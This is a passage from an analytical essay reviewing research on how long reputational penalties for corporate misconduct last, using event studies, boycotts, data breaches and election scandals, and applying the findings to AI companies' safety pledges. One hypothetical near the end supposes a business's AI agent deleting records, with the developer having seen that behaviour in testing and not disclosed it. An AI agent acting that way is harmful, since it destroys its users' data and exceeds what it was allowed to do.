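Karpoff and colleagues found that for each dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus another $3.08, of which $2.71 was due to lost reputation. They also roughly estimated *p*, the chance of getting caught. Enforcement actions were about 40% as numerous as corrections to published accounts, which would put *p* at 40%, or 80% if half of the corrections were for innocent errors.

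The method's weak point is that it counts as reputational any loss the researchers could not assign to another cause. They deliberately included the cost of distracted managers and new financial controls, which a company would bear even if outsiders trusted it as much as before. Investors might also decide that the company's growth prospects had been overstated along with its accounts, and a write-off would not capture all of that loss. The researchers tested much larger corrections and still reached the same broad conclusion. The total also errs in the other direction, because it leaves out the later losses of 190 of the 384 companies, which failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended.

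So companies seem to suffer severe reputational penalties for false accounting. But false accounts harm shareholders and lenders, who supply companies with money and can charge more for it next time.

### When the victims are outsiders

Pollution mostly harms people who have no dealings with the polluter. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost only about as much market value as the legal penalties cost them, which leaves little or no loss to attribute to damaged trust. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reran the original analysis and got the same result. In more recent cases, they found smaller falls in share prices and, again, no significant reputational penalty on average. In a 2012 survey of the research, Karpoff also judged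 the reputational losses from environmental violations negligible.

Polluters and companies that falsify their accounts differ in many ways, so it helps to compare types of misconduct within one industry. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) does this for companies that British financial regulators had fined. An American case can involve years of announcements, but the British regulators made only one, when they set the fine. The researchers therefore had a single date to study and an exact legal cost to subtract from the fall in market value.

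Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, but the researchers found no such loss when it had hurt third parties. Their earlier working paper, also called *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, put the average ratio at ten to one and likewise found reputational losses only when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors.

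The explanation is the same as in the product choice game, where a buyer withholds trust to protect herself. A customer who learns that a bank has misled people like her expects a bad deal and moves her money. If the bank instead neglected its money-laundering checks, its customers get the same service as before, and the victims of the criminals it served may never have had money there to withdraw.

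These results also count against the hope that customers will treat one broken promise as a sign that a company's other promises are unreliable. If customers did, a bank that wronged outsiders would lose business too, and its shares would fall. At least in British finance, investors did not expect that loss of business.

Most AI safety pledges also deal with third-party harm, such as deaths from a biological weapon made with a model's help. But a pandemic would kill customers and staff along with everybody else, so they have a personal stake in whether the company keeps its word.

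Customers who leave an AI company do little to protect themselves from a catastrophe it might cause. Closing an account at a dishonest bank protects a customer from that bank, but a subscriber who cancels her chatbot subscription faces almost exactly the same risk of a pandemic as before, because the company has lost one customer out of millions. She also loses a useful product, so self-interest gives her almost no reason to leave, even if she thinks the danger is large. Investors have a similar problem, since selling their shares in one AI company does not protect the rest of their savings from a catastrophe.

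The reply is more convincing when applied to staff. Relatively few people can build the most capable models, so a handful of departures can slow a company down. An event study would capture this only if investors expected the departures and knew how much they would hurt the company.

The British findings may also not apply to much graver harm. A fine for poor paperwork rarely makes anyone angry, but people might boycott a company that had risked thousands of lives, even if they gained nothing by it. The environmental studies give some reason to doubt that they would, though the averages in those studies could hide a few companies that the public did punish.

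### What a recovery does and does not show

Most of these studies measure a company's total loss, but others follow its shares for longer to see when they recover. Surendranath Jory and colleagues studied 80 American scandals involving chief executives between 1993 and 2011, including fraud, affairs and false CVs. According to the University of Sussex's summary, *Scandals not bad for business in the long term, study finds* (2015), shares fell by 6.5% to 9.5% in the first month, and shareholders lost an average of $1.9 billion per company. Three years later, the shares were performing as well as those of companies without a scandal.

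A share price falls on the day of the news by the value of all the losses investors expect, including those many years away. Later losses lower the price again only if they are worse than investors had forecast, so the share price does not show that the penalty lasted less than three years.

For example, suppose that companies A and B are worth $10 billion each, and that each has a scandal that investors expect to cost it $500 million in present value at a 10% discount rate. Company A's losses start at about $740 million a year and halve every six months. Company B's start at about $120 million a year and halve every five years. Both share prices fall by 5% on the day. If the forecasts are right, shareholders in both companies then earn the same return, counting dividends, as other investors, because the new price already allows for the losses. The two companies' returns therefore look the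 same, even though B's penalty lasts ten times as long as A's.

The finding that scandal-hit companies "matched" their peers could mean two things. If their shares only grew as fast as other shares after the first month, shareholders never recovered the initial loss. If investors had forecast the penalty correctly, this would happen however long it lasted. If the shares made up the lost ground, things turned out better than investors had feared. Investors may have overreacted or, as Jory suggests, the companies may have reformed, for instance by appointing independent directors. The companies went on to earn up to 10% more on their assets than their rivals, although this comparison leaves out any that did not survive.

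Measurements over several years are also very imprecise. If a typical share's return differs from its peers' by 30% a year for company-specific reasons, the average of 80 such shares over three years has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so researchers could easily miss a permanent loss of 8%. This is partly why Karpoff and colleagues counted only announcement days in their accounting cases, which took more than 50 months on average.

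For deterrence, though, the initial fall in share price is the more useful number. In the deterrence formula, the penalty is *L* / (ln 2/*h* + *r*) once somebody has noticed the broken pledge, and the reputational part of the fall is investors' estimate of that whole expression. A company can therefore estimate what a broken pledge will cost without knowing *L* and *h* separately. But the estimate is only as good as the investors' forecast, and it cannot show whether an audience remembers for six months or ten years.

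### Data breaches

Data breaches are useful to study because many similar ones occur on fairly random dates. Investors usually learn little from them about the quality of the company's products, so a fall in the share price is less likely to reflect other bad news.

Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, studied attacks on listed companies between 2005 and 2014. Shares fell by an average of 0.76% over the three days around the announcement, an average loss of $439 million per company. The fall was 1.12% when hackers took financial information such as card or social security numbers, but there was no significant fall when they took other personal data, such as medical records or emails. This fits the argument about who can punish, because customers seem to affect the share price mainly when they could lose money themselves.

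The companies that lost financial information also had slower sales growth for three years, so a three-day fall in share price can reflect years of losses. A second attack within a year did much more damage than a first one. Investors evidently remembered the earlier attack, or at least thought that customers did.

Equifax, a credit reporting agency, looks like an exception to the third-party argument. Its main customers are lenders, but the data breach it announced in 2017 exposed consumers' records. Two months later, its shares were almost a quarter below their price before the announcement. Some of that fall reflects the fines and lawsuits investors expected, so we can't tell from it how much of the loss was reputational.

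Other researchers have found that share prices react only briefly. Lange and Burger (2017), in *Long-Term Market Implications of Data Breaches, Not*, found that the gap between breached companies and their peers closed within 14 days. Tosun (2021), in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, studied 58 breaches at large American companies and found heavy selling and a significant fall in price only on the day after the announcement.

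A gap of about 1% is hard to track for even two weeks. If each share moves 2% a day for reasons specific to that company, the average of 58 shares will typically drift by about 0.8% over ten trading days, nearly as much as the original fall. The quick recovery might be real, but the data would often look like this even if the loss were permanent.

Tosun also compared the companies with similar ones for up to five years after the breach and found no significant change in any measure of performance. Chief executives' pay, dividends and research spending did change significantly, so the breaches seem to have had a more lasting effect on how managers ran the companies than on performance.

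*Hacking Corporate Reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2024) has the best evidence of a long penalty. It covers data breaches and 2,700 other events that damaged companies' reputations, taken from the data provider RepRisk. Share prices fell by about 1% to 1.5% around both kinds of event. The companies' market-to-book ratios, which compare a company's stock market value with the value in its accounts, then stayed lower for up to five years.

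This ratio is a better guide to duration than returns are. A company's accounts already include its past losses, so only the losses still to come hold down its market value relative to those accounts. In the earlier example, two years after the scandal, the remaining losses would reduce company A's value by about 0.3% and company B's by about 3.8%. A gap that persists for years therefore suggests that investors still expect losses, though the ratio can also fall for unrelated reasons. Akey and colleagues compared each company with others in its industry and year to reduce that problem, and they argue that hackers are unlikely to pick companies that are about to decline.

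They also found that companies spend money to win trust back. In the four years after a breach, companies gave roughly $0.7 million to $1.5 million more to charity each year than unaffected companies, and their political action committees gave $100,000 to $250,000 more per election cycle. The companies did not advertise more. Employees got a pay rise of $600 to $1,200 a year, but only if the hackers had taken employees' records.

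The donations and political contributions are tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that shareholders lose on the announcement. Companies with major government contracts increased their political giving the most. If this giving helps, a company can shorten a penalty cheaply without necessarily fixing what went wrong, and an AI company that had broken a safety pledge could do the same by courting the audiences that matter most to it.

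### When a court finds a company guilty

Surveys avoid the problem with recoveries because they ask people directly what they think of a company. In an article for Warwick Business School, Irina Surdu-Nardella describes a study she did with Giulio Nardella and Stephen Brammer of how companies' ratings changed after reports of irresponsible conduct. The ratings came from *Fortune* magazine's yearly survey, in which executives, directors and financial analysts rate the companies in their own sector. The study covered almost 4,000 events, according to *Do Corporate Scandals Have Any Lasting Impact on Brand?*, a BRINK interview with Surdu-Nardella.

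A company's rating tended to fall when a court found it guilty, but a report of misconduct alone did not damage the rating. Harm to vulnerable people, such as children working in a supplier's factory, made no significant difference either, which is a second piece of evidence that companies suffer little for wrongs to outsiders. Events far from the company's home market affected its rating less than nearby ones.

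A court ruling settles whether a company did anything wrong. Before the ruling, people gave the benefit of the doubt to companies they already considered responsible, which resembles the result by Cripps and colleagues that one bad sign hardly damages an excellent reputation. After a guilty verdict, those companies lost standing because people saw them as hypocrites. Companies with a poor record lost standing with or without a verdict.

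Most AI safety pledges have no court to rule on breaches. A company with a good reputation for safety could therefore break a vaguely worded pledge and keep the benefit of the doubt indefinitely. However, the survey covers only businesspeople and analysts, and Surdu-Nardella cautions that employees and customers may react differently.

### AI companies and the stock market

An event study needs a public share price, which Anthropic has had only since it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering, and was on track for a valuation of $2 trillion, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). OpenAI is still private. It ruled out a 2026 listing, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026), and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to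 First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected date.

OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025 and Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, when neither company had a daily share price. Private funding rounds set a price, but they are months apart, and a lot happens between them. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI recently cut its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had expected. Distrust could be part of the reason, but there is no way to separate it from investors' other worries. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have had public share prices throughout, but their other businesses are so large that unrelated news would probably hide the effect of a broken AI pledge.

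Researchers can now study Anthropic's shares, but with only one company they cannot average out ordinary price movements. At a $2 trillion valuation, a 3% move on an ordinary day would be $60 billion, which would hide a $10 billion reputational penalty. Investors who bought in November already knew about the February rewrite, so the price they paid included whatever they thought it would cost. The next rewrite will move the shares only to the extent that it surprises investors.

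Even a clear change in share price after a broken safety pledge would combine the penalty with the gain from breaking it, since dropping a burdensome safeguard saves money and may let a company release models sooner. Researchers can subtract the false gain from accounting fraud because the write-offs reveal it, but they would have to estimate the gain from a broken pledge separately. If Anthropic's shares rose on the news of a broken pledge, the penalty might still be large, but investors would think the gain was larger.

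## How long customers stay away

Researchers can use sales records to measure the size and length of a penalty separately, because the records show when customers leave and when they come back. A share price combines both in one number.

It is hard to estimate what the company would have sold without the scandal. Researchers often use a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in the company's sales with the change, over the same months, in sales that the scandal did not affect. If a hotel chain's revenue falls 6% while similar hotels' revenue rises 2%, the estimated loss from the scandal is about eight percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the two groups' revenue would have moved in parallel without the scandal.

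### Goya's missing boycott

In July 2020 Robert Unanue, chief executive of the Latin food company Goya, praised President Trump at the White House. Latino leaders called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters responded with a "buycott", buying Goya products to show support. Media outlets ran more than 1,500 stories with Goya in the headline, but only 18 mentioned the buycott, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023).

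Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu (2022), in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, studied the purchases of 33,486 households that had bought Goya at least once in 2019 or 2020, controlling for seasons, prices, holidays and the pandemic. Goya's sales rose 22% in the two weeks after the remarks, but the increase was gone after three weeks. Sales rose 56.4% in heavily Republican counties, but the new buyers there did not stay. Heavily Democratic counties had a modest boycott that lasted up to eight weeks, according to SciTechDaily.

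Latinos, Goya's most valuable customers, did not significantly reduce their purchases. Some of Goya's products, such as its adobo seasoning, have no close equivalent, and the researchers saw more political switching in canned beans than in spice blends. The boycott also had few potential participants, because only about 7% of American households bought Goya regularly, while anyone could join the buycott by buying a can of beans.

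### Why Bud Light's customers did not return

In April 2023, prominent conservatives called for a boycott of Bud Light after the beer brand ran a social media promotion with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer. The three Goya researchers tracked sales in a panel of 150,000 households and compared them with Bud Light's sales and seasonal pattern in 2021 and 2022. Their *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Harvard Business Review, 2024) reports that sales were about 28% lower in the first three months and 32% lower in the last quarter of 2023. Eight months on, the loss had not started to shrink, so its half-life could not be measured.

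Bud Light probably suffered more than Goya because its drinkers could find a near-identical product on the same shelf, while buyers of Goya's adobo seasoning could not. About 15% of loyal Bud Light drinkers moved their main spending to another brand as part of the boycott, and most of them chose Coors or Miller. Offending core customers does not explain the difference. Goya's customer base was the most Democratic among 300 leading packaged-goods brands before its chief executive praised Trump, whereas Bud Light's customers were near the political centre.

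A buycott did not make up for the loss either. Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023) attributes this to the company's public statement, and liberals criticised the brand for not standing by Mulvaney. People who drank mostly in company were more likely to give up Bud Light than people who drank in private, which suggests that some boycotted partly to be seen doing so.

Shops then made the loss harder to reverse. In the first three months, sales fell 32% in mostly Republican counties and 22% in mostly Democratic ones. The fall in Democratic counties later grew, though drinkers there had no obvious reason to become angrier in the autumn. The researchers think it grew because retailers and distributors had given Bud Light less space. In June, a former sales president at the beer's parent company had warned that retailers would reallocate shelf space in September based on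 the preceding months' sales (Fortune, 2023). Drinkers who had never heard of Mulvaney would then find less Bud Light and buy something else, giving shops another reason to cut back.

Bud Light's sales are still falling. Ryan (2026), in *AB InBev shifts Bud Light marketing as U.S. sales decline continues*, reports an analyst's estimate of 12.7 million barrels for American sales in 2026, down from 15.8 million in 2024. Sales peaked at 41 million barrels in 2007 and 2008.

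The boycott can't explain all of that. Mittal (2023), a marketing professor, called the Mulvaney episode "merely a triggering event" for a decline that had been building for years because of a mediocre product and poor management. Rough arithmetic supports at least the claim that the decline began earlier. If the boycott was still holding sales down 30% in 2024, Bud Light would have sold about 22.6 million barrels without it, which is still 45% below the peak. Its owner has also moved advertising money to Michelob Ultra, another of its beers, so nobody can now neatly separate the drinkers who hold a grudge from those who have stopped seeing the brand.

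### How typical these boycotts are

Researchers tend to study boycotts that became famous. Conway and Boxell (2024), in *Consuming Values*, instead searched news and internet trends for controversial stances that companies had taken. They found 117 and matched them to records from a payment card company that covers roughly a fifth of American consumption. They compared each company's sales with a series built from other firms' sales and the company's own past sales, and guessed customers' views from their donations.

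After a company took a widely known stance, the customers most opposed to it spent 11% less at the company in the following month, and those most in favour spent 19% more. Both effects faded but were still there a year later. So some customers hold grudges for a long time, though total sales may hardly change.

Few customers notice these events. By Conway and Boxell's measure, more than a quarter of consumers had heard about only three of the 117 stances. This suggests that *p* in the deterrence condition, the chance that the audience notices, is low even when a story gets plenty of coverage.

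A company that breaks a promise can't count on the 19%, because companies usually choose stances that their customers like. Still, a broken safety pledge might please the users who find safeguards a nuisance because they block requests or slow a product down.

### Customers whose data was stolen

Customers seem to forgive a data breach sooner than a chief executive's politics, even though a breach gives them a more personal complaint. Molitor, who studies information technology at Fordham University, used a difference-in-differences design to study a breach at a hospitality company that exposed more than 380 million customer records. He found that the company's revenue fell for about two months and then recovered. He suggests that customers give limited attention to privacy.

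In *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information*, researchers in India found a similar pattern after a breach at a food delivery platform. Digital payments fell 9% relative to cash payments, but the gap was gone three months later. Few customers left, even briefly. Breaches at a bank and an online grocer had even weaker effects.

Being a victim of a data breach does affect customers' spending at first. Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika (2018) compared a retailer's customers whose information was breached with those whose information was not, and found that the victims' spending fell significantly. This comparison isolates the effect of being a victim, but it misses any general loss of trust, because a drop in spending shared by both groups cancels out.

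The evidence for a longer penalty comes from Kamiya and colleagues, who found that sales growth slowed for three years after thefts of financial information. NBER's *Economic and Financial Consequences of Corporate Cyberattacks* (2018) puts the average drop in yearly sales growth at 3.2 percentage points. Stolen card numbers may worry people more than a stolen booking history does.

Switching chains also does little good for a hotel guest whose records have been exposed. She can't get them back, and she has no particular reason to think another chain protects its data better. Two months of irritation therefore seems about right.

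### Volkswagen and a false claim about the product

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting about 500,000 diesel cars with software that made them look clean in laboratory tests while they polluted more on the road. Volkswagen admitted the deception two days later. The exhaust mostly harmed the health of people who breathed it, but Volkswagen had also deceived its customers about what they were buying.

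Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2017), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, modeled how American buyers choose between cars on price, size, power, fuel economy and make, and estimated how their tastes changed after the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen sold 322,902 cars in the United States in 2016. They estimate that it would have sold 989,446 if buyers had not turned against the make, so this change in taste cut sales by 67%.

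Volkswagen clearly lost sales, but the true loss was probably well below 67%. The simulation restores buyers' old opinion of Volkswagen but leaves them newly suspicious of BMW and Mercedes-Benz, its closest substitutes, so many of those companies' customers switch to Volkswagen. It therefore doesn't predict what Volkswagen would have sold if it had been honest.

The other German carmakers also lost sales, even though a BMW had passed the road tests that led to Volkswagen's exposure. In 2016 they lost about 472,000 sales to lower regard for German cars and another 31,000 to falling demand for diesel. They gained 398,000 from buyers who left Volkswagen, for a net loss of roughly 105,000 cars, or 13%. The journal version of *Firms and Collective Reputation* puts the loss from lower regard alone at 34.6% of their annual sales.

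The sales data end in August 2016, so the penalty lasted at least eleven months, but its half-life can't be estimated from them. By contrast, the polluters in the event studies suffered no significant reputational loss on average. The obvious difference is that Volkswagen lied to its customers about the cars they bought. The scale of the news coverage may also have contributed, and one case isn't enough to separate the two effects.

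### Tesla and repeated offences

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, completed his purchase of Twitter in October 2022, later spent heavily on Republican candidates, and in 2025 led the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) uses monthly new-car registrations by US county to estimate how many sales Tesla lost as a result.

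Researchers first compared Tesla's sales in Democratic and Republican counties, but that comparison was unreliable because Tesla had already been gaining ground faster in Democratic counties before October 2022. They then tried two other methods. One extended the earlier trend in a straight line. The other compared Tesla with other electric and hybrid cars in the same counties, to account for any growing interest in such cars among Democrats. The two methods gave similar estimates. Tesla lost between 1 million and 1.26 million sales by April 2025, or 40% to 45% of what it otherwise would have sold. In the first quarter of 2025 the shortfall was about 60%. Nearly every lost buyer chose another electric or hybrid car.

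Analysts who spoke to Axios for *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) were sceptical of the estimate, which implies that Tesla would have sold around a million cars a year in the United States. Its best year there was 2023, when it sold about 671,000. Gillingham replied that Tesla could have made a million. A more basic worry is that the second method assumes only Musk could have made Democrats' and Republicans' preferences for Tesla over its rivals change differently. If other companies' new models suited Democratic buyers especially well, the method would wrongly attribute their success to Musk.

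Even half the estimated loss would be very large. But its growth over two and a half years is weak evidence that customers have long memories, because Musk kept giving people new reasons to be angry. The study can't show whether sales would have recovered within months if he had gone quiet at the end of 2022.

Tesla's ordinary sales figures were also misleading. At first they merely levelled off, while sales of other electric cars kept climbing.

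### Would users of AI stay away?

The chatbot market meets some of the conditions for a long boycott. Close substitutes are easy to find, as the people who quit ChatGPT in the 2026 boycott discovered, and subscribers can switch in minutes. They may lose saved conversations and an assistant that has adapted to their habits, but that loss is small compared with the cost of replacing a car.

Customers who can leave easily can also return easily. Coors tastes much the same every year, but AI companies keep overtaking one another, so a boycotter misses out again whenever the company she is avoiding releases the best model. Someone who bought a different car in 2024 is out of the market for years, while a chatbot subscriber decides again every month. My best guess is that a typical subscriber would stay away for months, unless the company keeps offending, as Musk did.

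Most people also use chatbots in private, as they do canned beans. The nearest comparison is the music service Spotify, whose subscriber numbers kept growing despite a boycott, according to Kellogg Insight. Tesla's case is a reason for caution in interpreting that growth, since a company in a growing market can lose a third of its would-be customers and still announce record numbers.

Business customers find it harder to switch. A company that has built its software around one model has to retest everything on another, and it may be tied to a contract until the renewal date. Few will leave in the first month of a scandal, but those that do leave are unlikely to return quickly, because they would have to go through the same process again. Purchasing departments could also have the same effect as the beer retailers. If a large firm removes a supplier from its approved list, its staff will keep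 using another product long after they have forgotten the reason for the change.

A small but lasting loss of business customers could therefore hurt a company more than a larger but brief loss of angry subscribers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scandal initially costs a company 10% of its yearly subscription revenue, and that this loss halves every two months. At a 10% annual discount rate, the total loss is about 2.3% of one year's subscription revenue. If the company instead initially loses 2% of its yearly business revenue, and that loss halves every five years, the total is about 8.4% of one year's business revenue.

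Volkswagen's customers illustrate the condition that AI safety pledges meet least well, which is that breaking the promise must affect the customer's own use of the product. Breaking a promise to hold back a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon doesn't affect how well the model drafts a contract. Breaking a promise to test models and report their limitations can affect customers directly, at least when they are businesses that let AI agents act inside their own systems. A bank whose agent deleted records would care a great deal if the developer had seen the same behaviour in testing and not disclosed it. Customers are therefore more likely to enforce pledges about testing and disclosure than pledges about catastrophic risk.

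Customers might also blame the whole industry, as American car buyers blamed BMW for Volkswagen's software. That would give rival AI companies a reason to press each other to keep their pledges. It would also reduce the penalty for the company at fault, because customers who think every developer is equally careless would see no better alternative.

Some penalties would barely show up in sales. Conway and Boxell, reviewing earlier research on companies' social conduct, found the strongest support for effects on employees. If a broken pledge drives away good engineers, sales may hold up until a later model disappoints, and by then the loss will look like the result of a poor product. Political penalties are even easier to miss. If one company's broken pledge leads to a law that burdens every AI developer equally, a difference-in-differences study that compares the company with its rivals will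 estimate no penalty.

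## How long voters, readers and test subjects remember

Sales records show when customers come back but not why. A customer who returns may have forgotten the scandal, or may remember it and no longer mind. If she has forgotten, a reminder could drive her away again.

News coverage of a scandal usually ends before people forget what happened. They then gradually stop recalling it, at least without a prompt. Their lower opinion of the culprit can last even longer, since people can distrust a company without remembering why. Web traffic is a fair measure of how long the public pays attention, while elections and experiments come closer to measuring recall and opinion.

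### How fast attention fades

Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, followed the daily readership of English Wikipedia articles about 8,921 events for 300 days each. Most of the events were deaths of well-known people, and the rest were earthquakes, plane crashes, mass murders and terrorist attacks. They described the decline with this curve:

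*S*(*t*) = *C*₁e^(−*βt*) + *C*₂*t*^(−*α*)

Here *S*(*t*) is the number of views *t* days after the peak, as a share of the peak. The first term represents readers with a passing interest. Its rate, *β*, is typically about 0.4 a day, so this group halves every 1.7 days. The second term represents readers with a lasting interest, and *α* is typically about 0.3, so this group halves each time the number of days since the peak grows tenfold, for example between day 20 and day 200. The second group becomes larger than the first after 10 or 11 days, with little difference between the five kinds of event.

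With these typical values, daily views fall to about 3% of the peak by the changeover and 0.8% by day 100, but they are still above 0.5% on day 300. These small daily numbers add up, so about 40% of the story's readers in its first 300 days arrive more than two weeks after the peak.

Some of that tail may be people who would have looked up the subject anyway, as Igarashi and colleagues suggest for celebrity deaths. Another formula fitted deaths and mass murders slightly better, so the fast-then-slow pattern is more certain than the exact curve. Igarashi and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found a similar pattern, over years, in attention to scientific papers, patents, songs and films.

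The sample also includes only events that the public noticed. The researchers began with about 23,000 events and dropped more than 60% of them because their articles never reached 1,000 views in a day or peaked too late. A broken AI safety pledge could easily be among the events they dropped.

The initial burst of attention has become shorter on social media. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) found that a hashtag stayed among Twitter's 50 most used for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Topics peaked about as high as before but rose and fell faster. Film ticket sales, Google searches and Reddit comments showed the same acceleration, while Wikipedia traffic and scientific citations barely changed. People seem to move on from a topic sooner but look things up at much the same pace as before.

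### Scandals in American elections

Readers can lose interest in a scandal and still hold it against the person involved. US House elections are a good place to look for this because every seat is up for election every two years and scandals are fairly common.

*The lingering effect of scandals in congressional elections* (Praino, Stockemer and Moscardelli, 2013) measured how scandals changed incumbents' winning margins. According to Pacific Standard's *That Lingering Whiff of Scandal Lasts About 4 Years*, the study used all House races from 1972 to 2006, a period in which 88 members had cases before the Ethics Committee. It allowed for the district's party leanings, the incumbent's earlier results and seniority, both sides' spending and the challenger's strength.

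The average member's margin fell by 12 percentage points in the first election after the scandal, was 5 points down in the next, and was back to normal by the one after that. The publisher's summary of *Throwing the bum out* (2013) puts full recovery at four to six years. A fall from 12 points to 5 in two years implies a half-life of about 19 months.

That figure covers only the members who survived. About a quarter of members resign or retire when a scandal breaks, and those who stay are three times as likely as other members to lose the general election and 11 times as likely to lose their party's primary. The members voters punished most had therefore already left by the second election, so the recovery looks quicker than it was. For those who lost their seats, the penalty was often permanent. Members could also survive more easily than a 12-point drop suggests, because the average House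 margin was about 33 points.

Other researchers have found initial losses of a similar size. *How Voters Punish and Donors Protect Legislators Embroiled in Scandal* (Hamel and Miller, 2019) compared members who had a scandal with similar members who did not. Those with a scandal lost about 4 percentage points of the vote, according to The Journalist's Resource. In a two-candidate race, each point a member loses goes to the opponent, so this is about 8 points of margin, compared with Praino's 12.

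Studies agree less about how long the penalty lasts. Pereira and Waterbury (2019), in *Do Voters Discount Political Scandals over Time?*, built on a list of 246 House scandals between 1972 and 2010 and recorded when each became public. Among members who stayed in office, only scandals that broke within 12 months of the election significantly reduced their vote. Voters apparently disregarded corruption cases from early in the two-year term, and strategic retirements did not explain the pattern.

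One study found that scandals had no effect after 12 months, while the other found a loss of 5 points two years after the first election. One possible reason is that the Ethics Committee cases were probably more serious than the average scandal on the longer list, and an official inquiry can keep a story in the news. Timing may also matter. If a scandal breaks close to an election, a voter can act on it while she is angry, which she can't do if it breaks early in the term. Once she has voted against a member, she may find it easier to do so again, even if she no longer thinks about the reason. Her lowered opinion would then have outlasted her memory of the scandal, though vote totals alone can't confirm this.

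Pereira and Waterbury found that sexual scandals were the one exception and hurt members throughout the term. They used Google search data to compare members from the same state who had different kinds of scandal in the same term, and the sexual scandals attracted much more attention online. They argue that heavy coverage makes a scandal easier for voters to recall later. If so, voters may punish a minor affair for longer than a serious financial offence because they heard more about it.

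Press coverage is far from certain, even for scandals involving members of Congress. The New York Times covered almost 56% of the scandals that Hamel and Miller identified, according to The Journalist's Resource. The researchers counted articles published in the 30 days after each scandal broke, as one of them explained in the Niskanen Center's *Why scandals don't add up to damage candidates*. A broken technical promise about model testing is much less newsworthy than most of these scandals.

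### What people think when somebody reminds them

In a longitudinal experiment, researchers ask the same people for their views more than once, so they can see whether individuals change their minds, which vote totals can't show. In Vonnahme (2014), *Surviving Scandal*, people who read about a candidate's scandal immediately thought less of the candidate. The effect shrank over time, especially among the candidate's supporters. An AI company's best customers, whose departure would cost it most, may likewise be the quickest to forgive it.

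Doherty, Dowling and Miller ran a survey experiment, described in The Monkey Cage's *Can Politicians Make a Come Back from Sex Scandals?* (2013), in which some people read about a recent transgression and others about an old one. A scandal from 20 years ago did about half as much damage as one from a year ago. If the damage falls by a constant percentage each year, its half-life is about 19 years, roughly 12 times the figure from the House elections.

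Participants in the experiment had just read about the scandal, so they could not have forgotten it. The 19-year figure therefore measures how slowly people stop minding a scandal they remember, while the election figure also reflects voters who no longer had it in mind. Together, the figures suggest that penalties fade mostly because people stop thinking about what happened.

The survey may exaggerate how much people care about old scandals. The political scientist Erik Voeten, who wrote the post, points out that participants probably took the mention of a 20-year-old scandal as a sign that it was relevant. They probably also assumed that the politician had not done it again, which would have made them more lenient. Participants also had nothing at stake when they stated their opinions.

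### What a lie adds

Politicians' scandals are only loosely related to broken promises, for which the closest evidence is a laboratory game. In *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006), 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds with what they believed was a single partner. In each round, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner then decided how much to give back.

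The researchers scripted the partner's choices so that it returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Before each of the first two rounds, about half the participants received a false promise that the partner would return $12. Before round three, some participants received an apology, a promise to return $9 every time from then on, or both.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much the false promises and the new promise changed the share of participants who passed the money. The last column gives the long-run level in the researchers' statistical model.

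| | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the earlier lies | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |
| Effect of a new promise, no earlier lies | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
| Effect of a new promise after lies | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 | +8 |

In round three, people who had been cheated were equally wary whether or not the partner had lied to them. Once the partner began to behave well, those who had only lost money came to trust the partner again, but many of those who had heard a false promise did not.

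A new promise greatly sped up the recovery, but only for a partner that had not lied. By round six, good conduct alone had produced nearly as much recovery. The apology made no significant difference in either case, although a longer one, or one with compensation, might have worked better.

Lying was profitable only briefly. Averaged over all the follow-up messages, a partner that lied would have earned $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, against $8.53 for one that took the money without promising anything. Over the next four rounds, the liar would have earned $3.95 a round against $6.48, losing its early gain of about $7 within three rounds. If the loss continued at that rate indefinitely, lying would be profitable overall only for a partner with a discount factor below about 0.77.

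A company that leaves a pledge on its website while ignoring it resembles the lying partner. One that openly withdraws its pledge is a little more like the partner that made no promise, though the match is loose because the company did once make one. The experiment therefore gives some reason to expect a quiet breach, once discovered, to do more lasting damage than an open withdrawal.

The experiment lasted only 90 minutes, so it tested whether participants would forgive, not whether they would forget. Each was paid for one randomly chosen round, worth at most $18. Trust was also easier to recover than it often is in real life, because participants saw what their partner would have returned even when they kept their money, whereas a customer who has left a company may never find out that it has improved.

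Participants also passed the money much less often in round seven, after the researchers announced that it was the last. Four rounds of good conduct did not convince them that the partner would behave when it had nothing more to lose. Game theorists predict this problem for a race with a known end.

### Why an old story can hurt again

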